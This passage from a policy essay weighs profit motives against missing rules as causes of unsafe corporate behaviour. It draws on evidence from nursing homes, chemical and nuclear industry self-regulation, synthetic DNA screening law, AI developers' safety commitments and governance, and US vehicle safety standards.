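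Konisky and Teodoro explain this by how each kind of manager pays for compliance. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. Regulators also have less power over public bodies. A fine on a city's water department falls on the residents the regulator is trying to protect, and the EPA cannot credibly threaten to close the US Navy. Among power plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act, public ones were about 20% less likely to be fined. Public bodies can also obtain exemptions from the law. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of rulings over whether its Tellico Dam complied with environmental law, Congress exempted the dam.

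These results count against the idea that removing shareholders is enough to ensure compliance, but they don't show that profit makes organisations safer. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the difference between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant. Fewer than a third of American hospitals are run for profit, so many of the hospitals counted as "private firms" were probably charities. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, suggest that some violations at public sewage works have causes outside the managers' control, and that motives other than money may make managers respond more strongly to enforcement.

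### Stronger profit incentives in nursing homes

The best evidence for the profit-motive view comes from American nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private-equity funds bought 1,674 of them. These funds buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to make a large return in a short time. Because every home was already run for profit, the study compares stronger profit incentives with weaker ones.

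After a private-equity buyout, nursing homes took in healthier patients, which hid some of the rise in deaths. A simple before-and-after comparison with other homes showed a rise of only 2%. To correct for the change in patients, the researchers used the distance between patients and private-equity homes. People tend to choose a home near where they live, so distance affects whether someone goes to a private-equity home, but it should have little to do with how ill they are. By this estimate, going to a private-equity home raised a short-stay patient's chance of dying, during the stay or in the following 90 days, by 11%. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated a 10% rise and 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

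The changes inside the homes fit the theory of the prison contract. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, spent 3% less time per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, and quality did not fall for the sickest patients, but the extra deaths were concentrated among patients at lower risk. Compliance with care standards also fell. These homes already operated under federal standards and received most of their money from the government, so the result counts against the view that having rules is enough.

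Gupta and colleagues conclude that restricting private-equity purchases of nursing homes would save lives, at least in the short run. They also think private-equity homes would probably behave differently if government payments rewarded good patient outcomes. Other research they cite supports this. One study found that private-equity buyouts increased nursing staff where homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they didn't. Another study, of five chains in Ohio, found little decline in quality but did not measure deaths. Strong profit incentives seem to be most dangerous where customers can't judge quality and payment doesn't depend on it.

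### Airlines and Chernobyl

American airlines compete under the same federal safety rules but differ in profitability, so they provide a different test. The economist Nancy Rose examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990). She found that less profitable airlines, particularly the smaller ones, had more accidents and incidents. An earlier study by Devra Golbe (1986) had found no clear relationship. If Rose is right, common rules did not make all airlines equally safe, but the danger came from making too little money, which can also happen to a charity or a state airline.

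Shortage of money also helps explain the other findings, because even owners who don't seek profit have to pay for safety. Public utilities struggle to raise funds for compliance, and the decline in nursing-home quality was concentrated in homes with larger debts and other liabilities.

The Chernobyl disaster is a stark example of danger without a profit motive. In April 1986 a reactor at the state-run Soviet plant exploded during a safety test. Its designers knew that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of lowering it, but had not corrected the flaw. The day before the explosion, a grid controller had postponed the test by about nine hours because the network needed electricity. In 1992 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's atomic energy agency, published a revised account that listed a regulatory regime too weak to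 counter pressure for production among the causes.

A production target can have much the same effect on safety as a profit target. Chernobyl shows that a disaster can happen when the state owns the plant, sets its targets and employs its regulator, though one accident can't show whether state enterprises are more dangerous on average than private ones.

### Who controls the AI developers?

Some AI companies have tried to restrain the profit motive through their own structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the first backers. The nonprofit's board kept control, and its duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity.

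That control was tested in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to put the mission ahead of investors, but they could not run the company without its staff and backers. The episode is weak evidence about safety, since the board never accused Altman of a specific safety failure.

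In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public-benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The change removed the cap on returns, so investors and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can gain without limit. The foundation kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors, so OpenAI formally remains under nonprofit control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before allowing the change. One requires the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

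Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has been a public-benefit corporation from early on. It added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit, not outsiders whom a model might harm.

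In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, prominent critics attacked its claim to be different. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also alleges that Anthropic has used its reputation for safety to attract investors, weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suit itself. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced that it had signed the statement.

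Most of these charges are what the profit-motive view would predict of a company that needs investors. Oliver Hart, of the prison example, is a signatory. But the preamble also describes "Anthropic and its rivals" as racing, as in the two-developer game, and the signatories don't claim that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. They don't propose a remedy either. The signatories Nate Soares, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerating AI, would be unlikely to agree on one.

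Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company takes part, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to hasty ones. The argument is coherent, but it can justify almost any speed, since a developer can always describe a rival as worse. It also depends on the assumption that Anthropic's presence at the frontier doesn't make its rivals hurry.

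Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). The crudest form of the profit-motive view would not predict that a company would hold back products shortly before a share sale. But Anthropic set the terms of the pause itself, a pause in general release does not necessarily slow the development of new models, and competitors can still release their own.

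### Different remedies, and where they fit together

The profit-motive view leads to remedies such as public ownership, nonprofit control, capped returns, or limits on who may buy a nursing home. The missing-rules view leads to penalties larger than what a company gains by rushing, inspectors who can detect the rushing, and rules that apply to every competitor.

Most of these remedies are compatible. A rule protects a careful company from being undercut, which makes it easier for its trustees to insist on care. Trustees or a mission can influence decisions that no inspector sees. The condition on OpenAI's directors combines the two approaches, because state officials obtained a commitment about whose interests the board may consider. However, directors of rival developers have no equivalent duty.

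The remedies conflict if a government treats public ownership as a substitute for regulation. Evidence from water utilities and Chernobyl suggests that a public operator needs an independent regulator at least as much as a private one does. Konisky and Teodoro list privatisation as a possible reform, along with tougher enforcement and subsidies to help public bodies comply.

Ownership also matters more when a rule leaves more decisions to the firm. A carmaker's motives matter little when the government can measure whether its cars leak fuel. Under California's law, AI developers write their own frameworks, so their owners and directors have far more influence over safety. This makes the case for regulating who controls the company stronger for AI than for cars.

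## Can companies bind themselves?

One firm's accident can ruin the reputation of its whole industry, which gives firms a reason to police one another. Two American industries have tried this on a large scale. Nuclear utilities set up a mutual inspection body in 1979, the year of the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Chemical makers began a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. The nuclear scheme seems to have changed how its members behaved. The chemical one achieved much less, at least on pollution.

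### Chemical makers after Bhopal

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, as King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could do little to repair its own reputation. The main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, therefore made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

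The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste and releases, but it decided by how much, and saving office paper could have counted. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never expelled one.

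Such a scheme invites free riders, firms that benefit from other firms' efforts without contributing. A dirty firm can join to hide among cleaner ones. Any member can also adopt the codes on paper and save money by not following them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so the firm that shirked bears only part of the harm.

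King and Lenox tested whether this happened. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic releases that plants must file with the EPA. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the plants.

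Members were dirtier than other firms in the same line of business when the programme began, though King and Lenox note that members may have reported their emissions more fully. In the simplest comparison, members also improved more slowly afterwards. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, but this second test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Neither test showed members improving faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the pace of improvement increased among non-members, not members.

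A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. After trying to correct for the kinds of firm that chose to join, it estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to losing several years' progress.

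Over the same period, however, membership seems to have prevented some accidents, with estimates ranging from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer a year for every 100 plants. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, the programme worked best where firms already had their own reason to take care.

From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and detected no effect of certification on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect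 on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results suggest that adding an auditor does not by itself fix a weak standard, though they don't prove that the audits were useless.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%. Without a comparison with non-members, we can't tell from these figures what the programme contributed.

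### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island thought obeying federal regulations was not enough and told the industry to police its own standards of excellence. The utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American company that operates a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it.

INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, including engineers on loan from other utilities. In 1991 it inspected each plant about once every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors. The teams measure the plant against objectives that go beyond the legal minimum, and the plant receives a numerical rating. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) counts more than 600 short-term staff loans in 2006. Engineers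 from rival utilities are hard to fool because they have the same expertise as the plant's staff, and they take what they learn back to their own employers.

INPO has no legal authority, so it applies pressure in steps. If a utility doesn't fix a problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the utility's chief executive, and then with its board. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, list changes of leadership and plant shutdowns among the possible results. According to the slides, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, after which senior executives reviewed INPO and gave it more authority. The last step is suspension, which INPO wrote in 2007 that it had never needed to use. A suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance, because the utilities' own mutual insurer reads INPO's reports.

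The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backs up INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Joseph Rees, whose study of INPO they cite, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and that government regulation limited competition among its companies. A utility that spent more on safety was therefore unlikely to lose customers to a careless rival.

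The industry's record improved. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its potential output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic emergency shutdowns. Radiation doses and staff accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels. These are INPO's own figures, and because every utility belonged, there are no non-members to compare them with. Nobody can cleanly separate INPO's contribution from the NRC's. Peer inspection also missed serious corrosion in the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which came to light in 2002, after two decades of such inspections. INPO blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture.

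Much of what INPO asks for also pays for itself. An INPO executive told E&E News that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million (Camacho, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026). Utilities therefore had a financial reason of their own to follow INPO's advice, while chemical firms usually had no such reason to follow advice to pollute less.

INPO keeps its reports secret from the public. It told GAO that publicity would make plant staff less candid and lead utilities to aim only for compliance. That is a reasonable worry, but in about twelve cases over two years, the NRC dropped plans for a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case involved badly set relief valves at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless.

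The regulator may also be tempted to do less. In 1982 the NRC cut back a type of special team inspection because INPO was doing similar work. In 2026 its chair, Ho Nieh, defended plans for fewer plant inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture was very strong. But INPO built its record while a powerful regulator backed it, so that record is a poor reason to weaken the regulator.

Voluntary membership is now under strain too. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some others said they might join, and one hoped to do so within the year. An adviser to the startup Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully. An accident at any of these companies could hurt the whole industry, as INPO keeps telling them, but each would still gain if the others paid for precautions.

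After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion killed 11 workers, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) wanted a similar safety institute for offshore drilling. It insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, and supplement government enforcement. The regulator might make membership compulsory if the institute proved effective. The commission also saw obstacles to copying INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes one of them, that only 26 utilities owned all the country's nuclear power sites.

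### From guidance to law in synthetic DNA

American biosafety policy relies heavily on conditions attached to research funding. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, requires institutions that take its money for genetic engineering to follow its safety guidelines. A private company that takes none is generally free to ignore them. The main exception is a set of federal regulations that bind any laboratory holding certain especially dangerous pathogens or toxins.

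The same gap affects companies that make DNA to order. A customer could order pieces of a dangerous virus and assemble them, so a careful maker screens both the sequence and the customer. Some of the largest makers have done this voluntarily since 2009 through an industry consortium. But a maker that skips screening can offer lower prices and faster delivery.

In 2024 the White House issued a framework for such screening. As a condition of federal funding, it required researchers to buy only from makers that followed the framework. A maker that sold to private customers could still decline to follow it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

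California has now made the 2024 version binding through AB 1864, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) reproduces the final text. The act applies to anyone who makes synthetic DNA in California or sells it there, and to makers of benchtop machines that let laboratories produce their own. It takes its technical rules from the federal framework. Wherever the framework uses the word "should", California makers must comply, while anything merely "encouraged" remains advice. Later federal revisions will not change these duties unless the legislature adopts them. Provisions due to start in or after mid-October 2026 apply a year later than planned.

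Each firm must post a public statement that it complies. A violation can cost up to $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The act creates no inspectors, so a false statement may go unnoticed until a journalist, a competitor or a test order exposes it. Still, a careful maker no longer has to compete for customers in California with makers that can legally skip the checks.

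### What AI developers promised

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models for dangers before release, let outsiders look for flaws, and protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. The average score was about half of the available points. On protecting model weights, eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they did not disclose, but outsiders could not tell.

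OpenAI also promised that month to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling very advanced AI. The team ended up with 1% to 2%, according to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026).

The commitments that companies made around the 2024 Seoul summit went further. Besides publishing a safety framework, each company promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below limits it had set. The companies set these limits separately, and Ayobami (2025) compares them in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Meta's framework called for safeguards only once a model had every ability needed for a given catastrophe, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it had some of them. Similar models could therefore count as dangerous at one company and safe at another. The signatories also promised to report publicly on what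 their models could do, but in March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models available, without the usual document describing its abilities and limitations. It published one some weeks later.

Some frameworks explicitly made their promises depend on what competitors did. A footnote in a version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached, or came close to, a dangerous level of ability without adequate protection. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. Ayobami finds Anthropic's clause understandable but worrying, because it lets companies that are racing each other decide whether to drop a safeguard. Such clauses have some merit, because in the game with two developers, a threat to match a rival's haste can keep both careful if they expect to go on competing and can see what the other is doing.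 But AI companies can't see much of each other's safety work, and a company under pressure may be quick to conclude that a rival has been careless.

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, explaining that it no longer felt "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas accepts this account and writes that competition left the company no choice. This is too generous, because Anthropic could have kept the promise and accepted the commercial cost, although its rivals might then have gained ground. A company that wanted to be careful but felt unable to because of competition could have given this explanation,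 but so could one that simply found the promise inconvenient. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to hold back new models shows that it can still restrain itself, but its customers and competitors know that it can also change its mind.

AI developers have some of the advantages that INPO had. There are few of them, and a disaster at one would damage the rest. But they compete for the same customers and investors, and none of these promises came with regular inspection by rivals or a penalty for breaking them. California's law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, though it still lets them rewrite those frameworks.

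Arbel, a law professor, thinks governments can strengthen such promises without mandates. He proposes tax credits for safety research, preference in government contracts and public awards. His model is the American tax credit for rare-disease drugs, which led wealthy companies to spend money where they otherwise would not have. He concedes that officials may struggle to distinguish safety research from work that only makes models more capable. He also argues that a culture of safety can come before regulation, citing INPO as an example, but the NRC was already licensing every nuclear plant when the utilities founded INPO. Rewards could lower the cost of safety work for developers that want to do it, but a developer in a hurry can forgo them.

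### Industry rules under government supervision

Congress has sometimes let an industry write its own rules and then made them binding. Thomas wants to apply this method to AI, using as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. All brokerage firms, more than 3,000 of them, must belong to FINRA, and their fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. It inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or ban them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals and requires that most of its directors come from outside the industry. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months, while some federal safety standards have taken a decade or more.

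The electricity grid has a similar arrangement. After a blackout across the northeastern United States in 2003, Congress gave a federal commission power over the grid's reliability. An industry association, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces the standards, while the commission approves them and can ask for new ones. Christopher Covino recommends this model for AI in an article for CEPA, a policy institute. He expects developers to prefer no rules, but thinks they may come to see supervised self-regulation as the lesser evil.

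Both writers would build on the Frontier Model Forum, an association that includes every major American developer except xAI. Under Thomas's plan, Congress would make membership compulsory and create an agency to supervise the forum. For example, if a new model scored above a set level on the forum's test of biological dangers, the developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If it released the model without doing so, the forum could suspend the model and fine the company, and if the forum failed to act, the agency could go to court. Careful developers would no longer fall behind hasty ones. An antitrust exemption would let the companies agree on safety rules, which they might otherwise be afraid to do.

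Critics can object that the companies would write lenient rules for themselves, and the history of finance partly supports this. In the 1990s investigators found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market had avoided certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide, and the SEC made the dealers' self-regulatory body give the public more seats on its board. Bernard Madoff later ran an enormous fraud from inside a member firm. Thomas replies that hiding would be much harder among a dozen AI developers than among thousands of brokers. This addresses fraud but not influence, since each developer would have a seat on the board and far more power than an ordinary stockbroker. Thomas would add independent directors and protection for whistleblowers, and he wants an agency willing to overrule the forum.

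That agency would need enough expertise to recognise a weak rule when the industry proposed one. CEPA's article makes a technically competent overseer a condition of the whole scheme. Yet one of Thomas's main reasons for relying on an industry body is that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who understand frontier AI. The agency supervising that body would have to recruit under the same rules, unless Congress changed them.

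## What did mandatory vehicle safety standards achieve?

Until 1966, American carmakers largely decided for themselves how safe a car should be. They usually argued that drivers cause crashes and that the remedies were driving lessons, traffic police and better roads. They were mostly right about the causes. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, published in 2008, drivers' errors and road conditions accounted for about 95% and vehicle failures for 2.4%. Executives also believed safety did not sell. Ford had advertised seat belts and padded dashboards on its 1956 models, and Chevrolet outsold it anyway.

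Doctors and engineers who studied injuries asked instead how crashes hurt people. In a crash, the car hits something, and an instant later the people inside hit the car. The car's design largely determines how much harm the second collision does, whoever causes the first. A rigid steering column can crush a driver's chest in a crash the driver would survive with a collapsible column.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought this argument to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). He accused carmakers of spending heavily on styling while neglecting known ways to protect passengers. His first chapter attacked the rear suspension of the Chevrolet Corvair, which he said could make drivers lose control. General Motors hired detectives to investigate Nader's private life, and in March 1966 its president apologised before a Senate subcommittee. Government tests published in 1972 found that the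 Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars. This weakened the book's most famous charge, but not the case for designing cars to protect people in crashes.

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in 1966. The act put the whole auto industry under federal safety regulation for the first time and created the agency that became NHTSA.

### How the act works

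A federal safety standard for cars must be "practicable", meet a need for safety, and be "stated in objective terms". The act defines the need as protection against an unreasonable risk of accidents, injury and death. A standard is objective if a carmaker and the government can each test a car against it and get the same result. Congress intended safety to outweigh cost, according to *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017), a history of the agency by two legal scholars. Congress also expected some standards to be technology-forcing, which means they would demand more than existing technology could deliver and set a deadline for developing what was missing.

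Carmakers certify their own compliance, and NHTSA later buys some cars from dealers to test them.

The act also lets the agency address defects, including those in cars that meet every standard. NHTSA investigates when complaints or crash reports suggest a pattern, and it can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Since 1974, manufacturers have had to repair recalled cars for free. Congress added the defect provisions almost as an afterthought, and reformers expected little from them because few crashes result from broken parts.

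European countries use prior approval instead. Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, an authority in one member state must approve it, after tests on sample vehicles and checks on the factory. The approval is then valid in every member state. European makers therefore get an official decision before they sell any cars. American makers can start selling sooner, but they risk having to recall hundreds of thousands of cars. Prior approval does not guarantee compliance, as Volkswagen showed by cheating on emissions tests.

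### The airbag rule

Standard No. 208 shows how hard it can be to require something the industry does not want. According to the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* opinion, the government issued about 60 official notices as it imposed, amended, withdrew, reimposed and again withdrew one requirement in the standard.

The original standard of 1967 required only seat belts. Most people did not wear them, so in 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed "passive restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything. These included airbags and automatic belts, which were attached to the door and wrapped around the occupant when it closed. By 1972 the rule required passive protection for everyone in the front seats of cars built after August 1975. Until then, carmakers could instead fit ordinary belts with an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until people buckled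 up.

Chrysler and other carmakers sued. In 1972 a federal appeals court agreed that the government could require passive restraints, but rejected the test procedure as not objective because the crash-test dummy was too loosely specified. The decision left the interlock option in place, and most carmakers chose it for their 1974 models.

Drivers hated seat belt interlocks. Supporters estimated that interlocks could save 10,000 lives a year, but in 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring them or any warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. Congress also gave itself the power to veto a future airbag rule.

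The requirement then changed with each new Secretary of Transportation. In 1976 William Coleman found passive restraints feasible and affordable but suspended the rule because he feared another public backlash. He proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars instead. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial and issued a new rule in 1977 that would cover large cars from the 1982 model year and all cars by 1984. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

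NHTSA had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 it was clear that they would put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and that owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. Under Reagan, NHTSA concluded that the rule might cost $1 billion and achieve little, and repealed it.

State Farm and other insurers, which had to pay for crash injuries, challenged the repeal. The Supreme Court held that an agency must justify withdrawing a safety standard as carefully as adopting one. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to do so, because it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone. The Court wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag", and that its choice of a poor seat belt was no reason to abandon a standard that airbags could meet.

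The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. The majority thought these might help people who wore belts only sometimes, since an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it. Some evidence supported this, as 84% of people used the automatic belts in Volkswagen Rabbits, compared with 34% for manual belts. But the cars with automatic belts also had interlocks, and their buyers had chosen the equipment. Justice Rehnquist, for the minority, thought NHTSA had adequately explained its doubts, and added that a new administration may weigh costs and benefits differently.

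The Court sent the decision back to the government without ordering anyone to install airbags. In 1984 the government adopted a new rule requiring passive restraints of some kind, which a later Department of Justice brief says was phased in over four years from September 1986. The rule would lapse if states containing two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts, provided those laws met federal conditions. Carmakers campaigned for such laws, and many states passed them, but too few met the conditions, so the rule did not lapse.

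The industry's attitude then changed. By 1990 Chrysler, which had fought the rule in court, was making driver airbags standard and advertising them. In 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats in all new cars from the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later. The requirement for cars took effect almost three decades after airbags were first proposed as a rule.

Airbags have saved fewer lives than NHTSA predicted in 1977, mainly because more people now wear seat belts. They saved an estimated 2,930 people in 2012, when nearly all cars had them, while belts saved about 15,500. The early bags also killed some children and small adults. The federal test required bags to protect an unbelted adult man, so they had to inflate with great force. NHTSA relaxed the test in 1997 to allow less forceful bags. Still, Mashaw and Harfst think that letting the industry set the timetable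 may well have led to more deaths.

### From rules to recalls

The airbag rule was an extreme case, but NHTSA also lost other early lawsuits. Courts ruled against it in six of the ten challenges to its standards between 1968 and 1978, including one over antilock brakes for heavy vehicles. Judges wanted evidence from real roads that a new technology would work. But carmakers could sue before anyone had tried to comply, so that evidence did not exist for a technology not yet in use.

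The same courts made recalls easy. NHTSA only had to show that a part important to safety had failed in more than a trivial number of cars. It did not have to explain the failures or show that anyone had been hurt. Failures caused by an owner's misuse could also count if the maker should have foreseen the misuse.

NHTSA came to rely on recalls, which were easier than issuing new standards. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980, while no major new standard for passenger cars took effect between 1974 and 1986. In some recent years, the number of vehicles recalled under NHTSA's oversight has been higher than the number of new vehicles Americans bought.

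Recalls can remove serious dangers, such as the Takata airbags whose inflators could explode. But Mashaw and Harfst found no solid evidence that the benefits of mass recalls come close to their cost, and the best studies they know of attribute at most 1% of crashes to manufacturing defects. They also cite a more favourable statistical study, which estimated that a recall reduces a model's accidents by about 10% on average. Both findings could be true, since a recall may help the owners of one defective model without much affecting the national number of crashes.

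After 2000, NHTSA returned to writing standards, mostly because Congress told it to. The new rules tended to require equipment that carmakers were already installing, such as electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. About half of new light trucks and vans had it in the 2007 model year, and the rule covered all new vehicles from the 2012 model year. Rules like this provoke few lawsuits, but they may do little more than speed up by a few years what the market would have done anyway.

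The regulatory scholar Cary Coglianese disputed this history before Congress in 2013, saying that a close look at the data does not support claims that rule-making slowed and recalls surged. Mashaw and Harfst reply that what matters is whether a rule makes companies do something they otherwise would not, and that counting rules does not measure this.

### How many lives did the technology save?

In the best-known estimate, NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane calculated that safety technology in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012 (*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, 2015).

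Lives saved cannot be counted directly, so Kahane estimated them by working backwards from the number of deaths. He used federal records of fatal crashes and NHTSA's evaluations of each device, which typically compared vehicles built just before and just after a model received it. A conference paper by Kahane illustrates the method with drivers killed in head-on crashes with other vehicles. Suppose 381 drivers died although they had airbags, seat belts and a steering column designed to absorb energy. Airbags cut the risk of death for such drivers by 25.3%, so without them about 510 would have died. Belts cut it by 42%, so without belts as well, 879 would have died. The improved column cuts it by 12.1%, so without any of the three devices, 1,000 would have died. The devices therefore saved 619 drivers for every 381 who died.

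| Technology | Estimated lives saved, 1960–2012 |
|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 |
| Frontal airbags | 42,856 |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 |
| Safer dashboards and interior padding | 34,477 |
| Side-impact protection | 32,288 |
| Better brakes | 18,350 |
| Child seats | 9,891 |
| Electronic stability control | 6,169 |
| Stricter rear-impact fuel test | 26 |

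Seat belts account for more than half of the total. The last row shows the change to Standard No. 301 that took NHTSA almost fourteen years. It saved an estimated nine lives in 2012, which was already within the range the agency had forecast for when all cars would comply.

Deaths of people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% per mile travelled between 1960 and 2012. Kahane attributes about half of this fall to safer vehicles, which reduced the risk of death by 56%. Everything else, including better roads and emergency medicine, less drunk driving and an older population of drivers, reduced it by 57%. The two effects multiply, so about 19% of the original risk remained (44% of 43%).

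Kahane's total of 613,501 lives saved is not an estimate of what federal standards achieved, for two reasons. The first is that it includes the effect of state laws requiring people to wear seat belts. The number of lives saved each year rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to 11,300 in 1988, as states began passing these laws, though most of the belts had been in the cars for years. The airbag rule may have saved many of these people indirectly, because its escape clause gave carmakers a reason to lobby for belt laws.

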